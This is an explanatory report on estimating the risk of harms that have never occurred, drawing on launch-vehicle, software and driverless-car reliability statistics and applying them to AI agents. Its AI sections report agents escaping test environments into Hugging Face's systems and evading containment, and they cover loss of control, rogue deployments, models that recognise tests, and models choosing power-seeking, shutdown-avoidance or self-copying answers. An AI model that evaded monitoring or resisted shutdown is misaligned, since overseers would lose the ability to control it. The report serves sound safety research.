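# Estimating risks from capabilities that have never been observed

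## Estimating harm that has never happened

Risk analysis studies what can go wrong with a system, how likely that is, and how bad the consequences would be. Where accidents are common, analysts can count them. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, give the example of car accidents, which kill tens of thousands of people in the United States every year. An analyst can split that figure by region, time of day or make of car without any theory of how people drive. The designers of a new reactor or spacecraft have no such count but still need an estimate. Before it certifies a reactor design, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident scenarios and adds up their probabilities. People who study advanced AI now have a similar problem. They want to know whether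 AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions on a computer, will become able to do serious harm that no agent has yet done.

A record with no accidents is consistent with both a safe system and a dangerous one that has run too briefly to have an accident. If a rocket's true chance of loss is 1 in 1,000 per flight, it has a 98% chance of completing 20 flights without a loss. If the true chance is 1 in 50, it still has about a two-in-three chance of doing so. A single success proves only that the reliability is above zero, and even 20 flights will usually fail to distinguish these two rockets, though the second is twenty times as dangerous. Youngblood and Dezfuli point out that engineers can demonstrate thrust or payload by running the machine, but demonstrating a very small risk that way requires a very large number of launches and many assumptions.

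### Three kinds of missing record

"It has never happened" can describe quite different situations, and the evidence available in each is different.

Sometimes a failure has occurred in similar systems but not in the one being studied. A power station's backup generator may have started every time so far, while generators of the same make at other stations have occasionally failed to start. The analyst then has a count of failures and must decide whether it applies to this generator. Youngblood and Dezfuli warn against treating such figures as constants of nature. A low failure rate for pumps at well-run plants reflects the standards people followed in building and maintaining them. Anyone who uses that rate for a new pump is assuming that its standards will be at least as rigorous.

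A first-of-a-kind system has no operating record of its own. *PRA In Design*, Youngblood, Dezfuli and Siu's account of a joint NASA and NRC workshop in 2009, contrasts the NRC, which mostly assesses reactors that have run for many years, with NASA, which often assesses vehicles that are still being designed and are sometimes unique. The components of a new system may have a history, but specialists disagree about how far "heritage data" from older systems applies to it. The first few flights of a new launch technology tend to be relatively risky because they expose ways of failing that nobody knew about or took seriously enough. Reliability then improves as engineers fix what they find. Youngblood and Dezfuli conclude only that, unless a new vehicle is atypical, there is a real chance of one or more failures in its first several flights.

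Harm is hardest to estimate when it depends on an ability no system has yet shown. Years in which no AI system did a certain kind of damage are weak evidence of safety if no system in those years could have done it. Similarly, a fence that has held a puppy for six months has hardly been tested if the puppy could not have jumped it, so those months are poor evidence that it will hold the grown dog. The owner would learn more from the height of the fence and how fast the dog is growing. An AI model may also have an ability that no test has yet drawn out, so a lack of observations does not establish that the ability is absent.

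### The vocabulary of probability

A *hazard* is a condition or ability that could lead to harm, whether or not it ever has. An icy doorstep is a hazard even if nobody leaves the house.

*Probability* is how likely an event is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%), such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. *Frequency* is how often something happens per unit of time or use, such as a bus breaking down twice a year. For rare events, the two are nearly equal. An accident with a steady frequency of 0.01 per year has a probability of just under 1% in any single year. Over a century, however, the expected number of accidents is 1, while the probability of at least one is about 63%. The distinction matters most for events that can happen only once, such as AI agents gaining a certain ability by 2030. Such an event can have a probability, but nobody can observe its frequency.

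A *prior* is the probability distribution that someone holds before taking new evidence into account. Suppose one in ten used cars of a certain model has a bad gearbox. A buyer who knows nothing else starts with a prior of 10% for a bad gearbox and 90% for a good one. Suppose also that a bad gearbox goes unnoticed on half of all test drives, and that a good one never causes trouble. After one smooth drive the probability of a bad gearbox is

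(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5%.

The smooth drive roughly halved the estimated risk, and most of what remains comes from the prior, the assumption we started with. Because the clean record is short, two careful people with different priors can look at it and disagree.

Priors often come from a *reference class*, the group of past cases used to judge a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for an 18-year-old can look at all 18-year-old drivers, all drivers of the same car model, or all drivers in the same town. Each group has a different accident rate, and the insurer can't tell from the rates alone which group is right.

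The last distinction is between chance variation and lack of knowledge, which specialists call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A fair coin involves only chance variation, because we know the odds but still can't predict the next toss. A bent coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, when we have no clue which, also involves lack of knowledge. The probability of heads on a single toss is 50% for both coins, but the probability of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000 for the fair coin and about 1 in 6 for the bent one. We also learn something about the bent coin's next toss each time we toss it, unlike with the fair coin.

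This distinction matters in practice. If a thousand machines share one design and nobody knows whether the design has a serious flaw, their failures will tend to occur together, as the heads do with the bent coin, and a low average failure rate is falsely reassuring. The same is true of many copies of one AI model. Participants in the 2009 workshop said the difference between ignorance and uncertainty is one thing that weakens decision-makers' confidence in risk estimates. They also observed that analysts can be tempted to leave uncertainties out, or to use improvised methods that understate them.

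### Dangerous AI autonomy

*Dangerous AI autonomy* is the ability of AI agents to pursue and sustain harmful activity without human direction and despite efforts to stop them. This is narrower than the everyday worry about AI "getting out of hand". It excludes misuse, such as using an AI model to write a computer virus, because a person is directing the model. It also excludes a society slowly handing its decisions to machines, because the society could lose control of them without any agent resisting efforts to stop it.

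The term refers to an ability, and the outcome people fear from it is usually called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report names three conditions for such an outcome, and the same division is useful for any harm by AI agents.

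*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries. Bengio and colleagues list capabilities such as making and carrying out long plans, evading monitoring, deceiving people, and creating or maintaining copies of itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sensibly proposes calling a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm.

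*Propensity* is how likely a system is to attempt a given action when it could, and it varies separately from capability. A disobedient model can be too incompetent to cause harm, and CSIS notes that a malicious user can make an obedient one dangerous.

*Opportunity* is what an agent's surroundings allow it to do. It depends on how critical the systems it touches are, what channels it can reach, and what permissions it has. An agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Monitoring and security reduce opportunity.

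Multiplying the three probabilities gives a rough estimate of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that agents will have the necessary capability in a given year, a 10% chance that at least one capable agent then makes an attempt, and a 20% chance that an attempt succeeds against the defences. The product is 1%. Each probability has to be conditional on the ones before it, because the three tend to be correlated. More capable agents are better at evading monitors, and their owners are likely to trust them with more access.

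When agents perform many tasks, a low propensity to attempt harm on each task is weak protection unless capability or opportunity is also low. If agents attempt something harmful once in a million tasks, and people give them ten million tasks a week, they will make about ten harmful attempts a week.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a *rogue deployment* as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. By December 2026, agents had done part of what this definition describes, but there had been no sustained rogue deployment that held out against shutdown. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents under test at OpenAI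 left their isolated environment in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents of agents evading containment. In October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, and no widely reported incident between then and early December changed that.

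Statements about what AI agents cannot do go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require. Within months, agents were carrying out intrusions that lasted for days.

People also disagree about how to interpret the incidents. Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) said the agents in a case involving Anthropic, another AI developer, were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". If the critic is right, the case is still good evidence about capability but much weaker evidence about propensity.

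### The price of waiting, and of false alarms

Waiting for failures and learning from them is a reasonable strategy for many technologies, provided the failures are tolerable. Launch vehicles became more reliable largely because engineers studied what went wrong and changed the design, and Youngblood and Dezfuli advise dealing with unknown causes of failure by learning from operating experience as fast as possible. A company can lose an uncrewed rocket and build another. But if the first failure is a reactor accident that contaminates a region, or a group of AI agents that nobody can shut down, most of the damage will be done before anyone can learn from it. Smaller anomalies may give warning first, but there is no guarantee that they will occur or that anyone will recognise them.

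Acting early also has drawbacks. Adding layers of protection to a spacecraft increases its mass, volume and expense. Restricting AI agents in important settings means giving up some of their benefits, including for defence. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown real-world software vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches. Repeated false alarms also reduce credibility, which makes people slower to respond to a real one. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

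A very rough estimate of risk can be good enough, depending on where the decision threshold falls. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would certainly prevent an accident that costs $1 billion. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the accident is above 1 in 500. An analyst who can say only that the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 can't tell whether the precaution is worthwhile. The expected loss it avoids is $100,000 at the low end and $10 million at the high end, so narrowing the range would be worth paying for. If the whole range were above 1 in 500, the precaution should go ahead, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change that decision.

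Several methods can narrow the range without waiting for an accident. Statistical bounds turn a run without failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. When that limit is too loose to be useful, analysts can start from the record of similar systems and revise the estimate as the new system gains experience. Fault trees and event trees estimate the risk of an accident by tracing how individual failures combine to cause it. Since no such model is complete, analysts can add an allowance for unmodelled causes. Near-miss analysis estimates how close events involving reactors, spacecraft and now AI agents came to disaster. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists, in a form that others can later check against events. Trend extrapolation projects measured capabilities forward to the level at which a harm becomes possible. Forecasts of first appearance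 cover abilities that no system has shown, for which there may be no score above zero to extrapolate. An inability argument is a case that a system is safe because it lacks an ability the harm requires.

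## What a run without failures can prove

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance p of failing on every trial, and it completes n trials without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A clean run would be surprising if p were large, so it is evidence against large values. To get an upper limit, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

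(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The limit is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000, so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many trials.

This limit has "95% confidence", which means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a run this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit. That claim would require a prior, and the calculation above doesn't use one.

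### The Shuttle's first 24 flights

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, in January 1986. With n = 24, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 11.7% per flight.

Two well-known formulas give a single estimate instead of a limit. Pierre-Simon Laplace started from a prior on which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the average of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2), as if he had seen one success and one failure before the trials began. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance recommends, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. It is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure, and its updated average is 0.5/(n + 1).

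| Method | Average estimate after 24 clean flights | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | none | 11.7% |
| Laplace's prior | 1/26 = 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/25 = 2.0% | 7.6% |

The 11.7% figure is the highest loss rate that the record does not rule out, while 3.8% is an average over all the rates that remain possible. The prior explains little of the gap, since an upper limit calculated from Laplace's prior is 11.3%, almost the same as the limit without a prior.

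The gap between 3.8% and 2.0%, on the other hand, comes entirely from the choice of prior, which doesn't depend on the flights. When no failure has occurred, the only failure in the calculation is the imaginary one, so replacing it with half a failure roughly halves the answer. The choice would soon become unimportant if real failures occurred. With 10 failures in 1,000 trials, the two formulas give 1.10% and 1.05%.

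Analysts need an average to calculate the expected loss for a cost-benefit comparison, and the limit to judge how bad things could be. NASA later reconstructed the risk on those early flights, and its estimate was closer to the limit than to either average.

### The cost of a billion hours

The rule of three requires very long tests when the tolerable failure rate is tiny. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the requirement isn't excessive. But showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

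Littlewood and Strigini ask how long software will keep working once it has run for t₀ hours without a failure. They assume a constant failure rate λ, and represent ignorance by treating every positive value of λ as equally likely. After the clean run, the updated probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). For any given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging that chance over the updated density gives

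P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has even odds of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. Even odds of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours already observed without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini agree that this prior is unrealistic, since nobody is this ignorant about software written by competent engineers. They therefore also work backwards, calculating what an assessor would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already put that chance at 46%, and the test raises it only to 50%. Almost all of the final confidence was there before the test, so the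 assessor needs other good grounds for it.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year. Their requirement allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and they point out that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

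Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Using data on six programs, they calculated that just finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less. The second was to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. This would work well if the versions failed independently, but when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

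The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, with less extreme numbers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, and the aim is to estimate their rate to within 20%, the distance rises to 8.8 billion miles. Counting works well for common harms but is impractical for rare, severe ones. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

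Regulators have responded in different ways. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini criticise set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good development practice. British nuclear guidance of the time told assessors never to credit safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, which pushed designers towards separate backup systems. Readers have often attributed a fixed limit of this sort to Littlewood and Strigini. In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny this and say that what an assessor can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

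### Starting from part of a prior

If strong conclusions require strong prior beliefs, an assessor needs a way to use those beliefs without inventing detail that the evidence doesn't support. A full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every range of possible failure rates, and few people have grounds for that many judgments. They may, however, know enough about how similar projects turned out to make one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this system meets its design target".

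Conservative Bayesian inference uses only that statement. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with it, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion given the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless cars. In its hypothetical example, a company has designed a car to be 100 times as safe as a human driver and wants to show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

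When there have been no deaths, the worst prior is simple. It puts the favourable 90% exactly at the design target ε, because the assessor's belief allows nothing worse. It puts the other 10% just above the limit p that the company wants to establish, where clean miles do the least to rule it out. The starting odds are then 9 to 1 and the company needs 19 to 1, so the clean miles must multiply the odds by about 2.1. The required distance is

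n = ln(2.1) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the target needs the odds to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues also show that under this prior no amount of clean driving can justify a claim stricter than the design target, since the assessor never had a reason to believe anything better.

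The same calculation for the Shuttle shows how much the result depends on that one statement. Before the first launch, an assessor might have been 90% confident that the chance of losing a vehicle was below 1 in 1,000 per flight. After 24 flights without a loss, that assessor could have claimed 95% confidence that the chance was below 3.2%, instead of 11.7%. The reassurance would have been misplaced even though the arithmetic was correct. The method protects against unjustified detail in a prior, but not against a mistaken belief that the assessor sincerely holds.

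However, the exact shape of the prior, which people usually choose for convenience, can greatly change how much testing is required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the claim that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. Under Laplace's prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to support the claim. When they keep only the probabilities that Laplace's prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates, and assume the worst within each range, the requirement rises to 46,861 demands, about ten times as many.

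### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that test conditions match conditions of use. Real tests usually violate at least one of these assumptions.

Independence fails when trials resemble each other too closely. Suppose testers run an AI agent through 300 scenarios, 100 times each, and see no failures in 30,000 runs. If the scenario almost entirely determines whether the agent fails, they have effectively done about 300 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, not 0.01%. Salako and Muhammad report that in work on correlated test results, even small departures from independence significantly affected what an assessor could conclude.

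A system's past record is weaker evidence about its future once the system changes. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a company releases version B of a car after version A has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no clean miles of its own. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than A did, partly because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that B meets the design target.

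AI developers replace their models every few months, often to make them more capable. The assumption that a new model is no worse than the last one is therefore doubtful for any harm that depends on capability.

The third assumption is often the hardest to check. A program's reliability depends on the inputs it receives, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. AI models add an unusual complication because some can recognise when they are being tested. Users also do things that testers never thought of, and some try to make the model misbehave.

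Testers also have to notice failures when they happen. In their 2011 follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini observe that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so more of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the method for checking each answer. If an automated grader catches only half of all failures, the upper limit after n apparently clean runs is 6/n instead of 3/n. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study incomplete logs, which record when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They find that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic.

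### Thirty thousand clean runs of an AI model

Suppose all the assumptions hold, and an AI model completes 30,000 varied test runs without once taking a particular harmful action, such as trying to disable its monitoring. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That might be an excellent record for a human employee, but a widely used model may run millions of times a day, and a rate just under the limit would produce almost 100 failures per million runs.

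The true rate could be much lower. An agent that attempts something harmful once in a million tasks would pass this test 97% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need three million tasks with no harmful attempt.

Littlewood and Strigini's question about the next stretch of operation also applies here. After 30,000 clean runs, the chance that the next million will also be clean is about 3% under Laplace's prior and about 17% under the Jeffreys prior. Neither is reassuring if a single failure would be a disaster. The sixfold difference comes from the choice of prior, which the test results can't settle.

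### Looking past the count

Researchers can learn more from a run without failures than the fact that nothing failed, just as a bridge inspector learns more by measuring how far each beam bends than by only counting collapses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate how likely it was to give a particular harmful answer even when it gave a harmless one.

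*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures that a test was too small to find. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's response to it shows the behaviour being studied. This probability is negligible for most queries, so much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest. A larger deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than any in a small test, and the method estimates how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

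Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest score expected among n queries rises linearly with log n if the tail of the distribution has a common form known as Gumbel. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries in deployment.

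Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 1 in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will have 1 in 10. A tester who only counted harmful answers would probably have seen none in the first 1,000 queries.

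The main experiments tested whether models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated large sets of queries, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared these with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. This is an advantage because underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here. Still, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A developer can use such forecasts as a warning of a problem, but they are too rough to certify that a model is safe.

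A second set of experiments tested behavior closer to dangerous AI autonomy. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, many different system prompts, the standing instructions a business writes when it sets up a model for a job. They then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own files elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above one half, the case where a developer would most want a forecast, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

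The simulated deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, and both drew their queries from the same source. So the method addresses scale, but not users who adapt or new kinds of use. It also needs an elicitation probability for each query, which takes little compute to calculate for one fixed sentence. But an agent can do harm through many different sequences of actions over several hours, and estimating their combined probability would mean running the same long task many times.

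Extrapolation also needs a measurable signal, and a behaviour may be so rare that no test query produces one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10^10 from 1 in 10^20, because the count will almost always be zero in both cases. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to get around this by analysing the model's internal workings instead of searching for an input that makes it fail.

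A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes describing the possible inputs as a probability distribution and calculating approximately how each layer changes it. A detector at the end outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for anything else. The estimated risk is the probability that the final distribution assigns to 1, and calculating it doesn't require finding a catastrophic input. In the centre's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with probability 1 in 100. If the features are independent, the combined probability is 1 in 10^40. If they share a common cause, it could be as high as 1 in 100, so an accurate estimate requires an accurate account of how the features are related.

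This research has not yet produced a working tool. The Alignment Research Center reports that its methods had not beaten importance sampling, an older technique in which testers draw risky inputs more often and then correct the estimate to account for this. It also says that nobody yet knows how to build a detector that reliably recognises catastrophic actions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes a different approach to probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before, and ordinary sampling can estimate the chance of each step. This requires a score that rises as the model gets closer to the event. For a single word, an obvious score is how close the word is to being the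 model's top choice. It is much less clear what the score would be for an agent that might, over several days, escape its operators' control.

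## Borrowing the failure record of similar systems

A rocket that has never flown has no flight record, but its predecessors do, and many of them failed. Engineers can use that record to form a prior for the new rocket, rather than starting from imaginary failures as Laplace's and Jeffreys's formulas do. It is difficult to decide which systems are similar enough to include.

The simplest method is to pool the records and take the average. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compiled the launches of 19 rocket families that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of the families flew at least five times, and 21 of their 75 first-five launches failed, or 28%. Across all 3,665 launches by the 19 families, 251 failed, or about 7%. An engineer who used the long-run average for a rocket's first few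 flights would have understated the risk by a factor of four, because that average mostly describes rockets whose early design errors engineers have already fixed.

Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted failures on the first and second flights of new or significantly modified rockets since 1980, including only developers with at least five previous successful launches. They found 15 failures in 151 flights, or about 10%, with 90% confidence limits of 1 in 16 and 1 in 7. Those limits apply to the group's average failure rate, and an individual rocket's rate could be much higher or lower.

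### From an average to a prior

Suppose an analyst treats all 151 flights as if the new rocket itself had made them. If the rocket then failed on each of its first three flights, the estimate would rise only from 9.9% to 18/154, or 11.7%. That figure is implausibly low because the analyst has assumed that every rocket in the group has the same failure rate, so three more flights hardly change the estimate.

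A better model lets the rates differ and uses a probability distribution to describe how they vary across the group. The usual choice is the beta distribution, whose density at a failure rate p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

Its mean is α/(α + β), and the sum α + β is roughly the number of trials that the prior is worth. If the new system fails x times in n trials, the updated distribution is another beta distribution, with α + x in place of α and β + n − x in place of β. Its mean is

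(α + x)/(α + β + n) = Z × (x/n) + (1 − Z) × α/(α + β), where Z = n/(α + β + n).

The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the system's own failure rate and the group's. The system's own rate gets more weight when its record is longer and when the group's members differ more from one another.

Two beta priors for a rocket's failure rate can have the same mean of 10% but describe different groups. A prior with α = 1 and β = 9 describes a group whose failure rates vary widely, while one with α = 10 and β = 90 describes a group whose failure rates are similar. If a new rocket fails once in its first two flights, the first prior gives an updated estimate of 17% and the second gives 11%. If it instead flies 24 times without a failure, the estimates are 2.9% and 8.1%. The estimate therefore depends on how much failure rates vary within the group, as well as on their average.

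In empirical Bayes, analysts estimate α and β from the group's own data. In *Empirical Bayes Estimates of Development Reliability for One Shot Devices*, Quigley, Bedford and Walls applied this method to a redesigned device that has to work the first time someone uses it. They and the device's engineers listed 31 basic failures that could stop it working, and found relevant records from earlier designs for 23 of them. They assumed that the failures' probabilities all came from a common distribution, so a failure that had never occurred in 100 earlier units still received an estimate above zero, based partly on how often the other failures had occurred. The biggest contributors to the estimated risk were failures that lacked historical data and had already worried people during the design review.

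Small records may reveal little about how much systems vary. In the table that Benjamin and colleagues compiled, the number of failures in a family's first five launches ranges from zero to three. If every family had the same 28% failure rate, the variance of that number would be 5 × 0.28 × 0.72, or about 1.01. The actual variance is 0.97. An empirical Bayes calculation from these counts alone would therefore find no differences between the families and give a new rocket's own flights no weight. But five launches per family are probably too few to show the differences, because over the long run Ukraine's Tsiklon failed in 7 of 249 launches and the American Atlas in 39 of 297, a gap far too large to be luck.

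Hierarchical Bayes deals with this by putting a prior on α and β too. Parts of the nuclear industry use such two-stage models. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues object in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…* (2020) that few assessors can justify a distribution over distributions. They also point out that the method works only if experience with the old systems applies to the new one, which is often hard to show for software.

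### Building a rocket's estimate from its parts

A rocket with many engines has more ways to fail than a simple one, so the average failure rate for all new rockets may not suit a particular design. Cross and Vesely therefore also sorted the 15 failures by the type of part responsible and divided each count by the number of parts of that type flown. They then applied these rates to a hypothetical two-stage rocket.

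| Part | Failures / parts flown | Number on the new rocket | Chance of failure, all parts new | Chance of failure, with heritage credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 2 / 151 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 / 203 | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Solid-fuel motors | 1 / 161 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 / 148 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Stage separation | 3 / 220 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
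| Separation of the payload's cover | 3 / 149 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Steering of engines and motors | 1 / 512 | 7 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| **Whole rocket** | | | **13.4%** | **9.0%** |

The rocket succeeds only if every part works. If the parts fail independently, its chance of failure is one minus the product of the parts' chances of success, or 13.4%. This is higher than the 10% average because the rocket has more engines than most.

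The last column includes credit for parts that have already flown on other rockets (heritage). Cross and Vesely treated the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and their steering systems as if each had already completed five flights. This cut the total by a third, to about 0.09. The upper-stage engines went from the largest contributor to one of the smallest.

The size of the credit depends on how fast reliability improves. For the whole rocket, Cross and Vesely estimated a failure probability of 13.4% before any flights, 7.0% after one clean flight, 2.4% after five and 1.3% after ten. A beta prior equivalent to only 1.1 flights reproduces these figures almost exactly, and it is so weak that a single success nearly halves the estimated risk. But Benjamin and colleagues found that the failure rate typically took about 40 flights to halve in four rocket families, including the Space Shuttle.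 The two results aren't directly comparable, because Cross and Vesely's figures assume that no flight fails. That assumption is optimistic for the upper-stage engine in the example, which had a design-related failure before its many successes.

History gives some support for heritage credit. The designers of the American Delta rocket started from Thor, an earlier rocket that had failed in five of its ten first-year launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Delta failed once in its first five launches. Atlas, designed from scratch, failed three times in its first five launches and ten times in its first 19.

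But a part can have an excellent record and still fail in a new vehicle. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of Europe's Ariane 5, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4. Its designers wrongly believed the new rocket would be no harder on the unit than the old one. Cross and Vesely also caution that new rockets, especially those with new technology, may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

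### The American launch-licensing rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires operators of the commercial launches it licenses to estimate the chance of failure when they calculate the risk to the public. Under section 450.131 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, if a vehicle has flown fewer than two times, the estimate must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once the vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must account for all of that vehicle's flights "in a statistically valid manner", according to the government's online edition of the code (the eCFR).

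The FAA's 2025 draft guidance, *Probability of Failure*, explains how operators can use the failure record of similar vehicles. They should normally keep that record in the calculation after the second flight, since two flights provide so little evidence, and combine it with the vehicle's own record by a Bayesian update. They may drop the borrowed record once the vehicle has flown enough to show that its failure rate is clearly different. The predicted failure rate should not normally be lower than the vehicle's own observed rate.

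The FAA also suggests a check after each failure. If P is the predicted probability of failure, the operator should reconsider the method when the last two failures came fewer than 1/(1.5 × P) flights apart. With a prediction of 8%, the threshold is about eight flights, so failures on flights 10 and 15 would be close enough to prompt a review.

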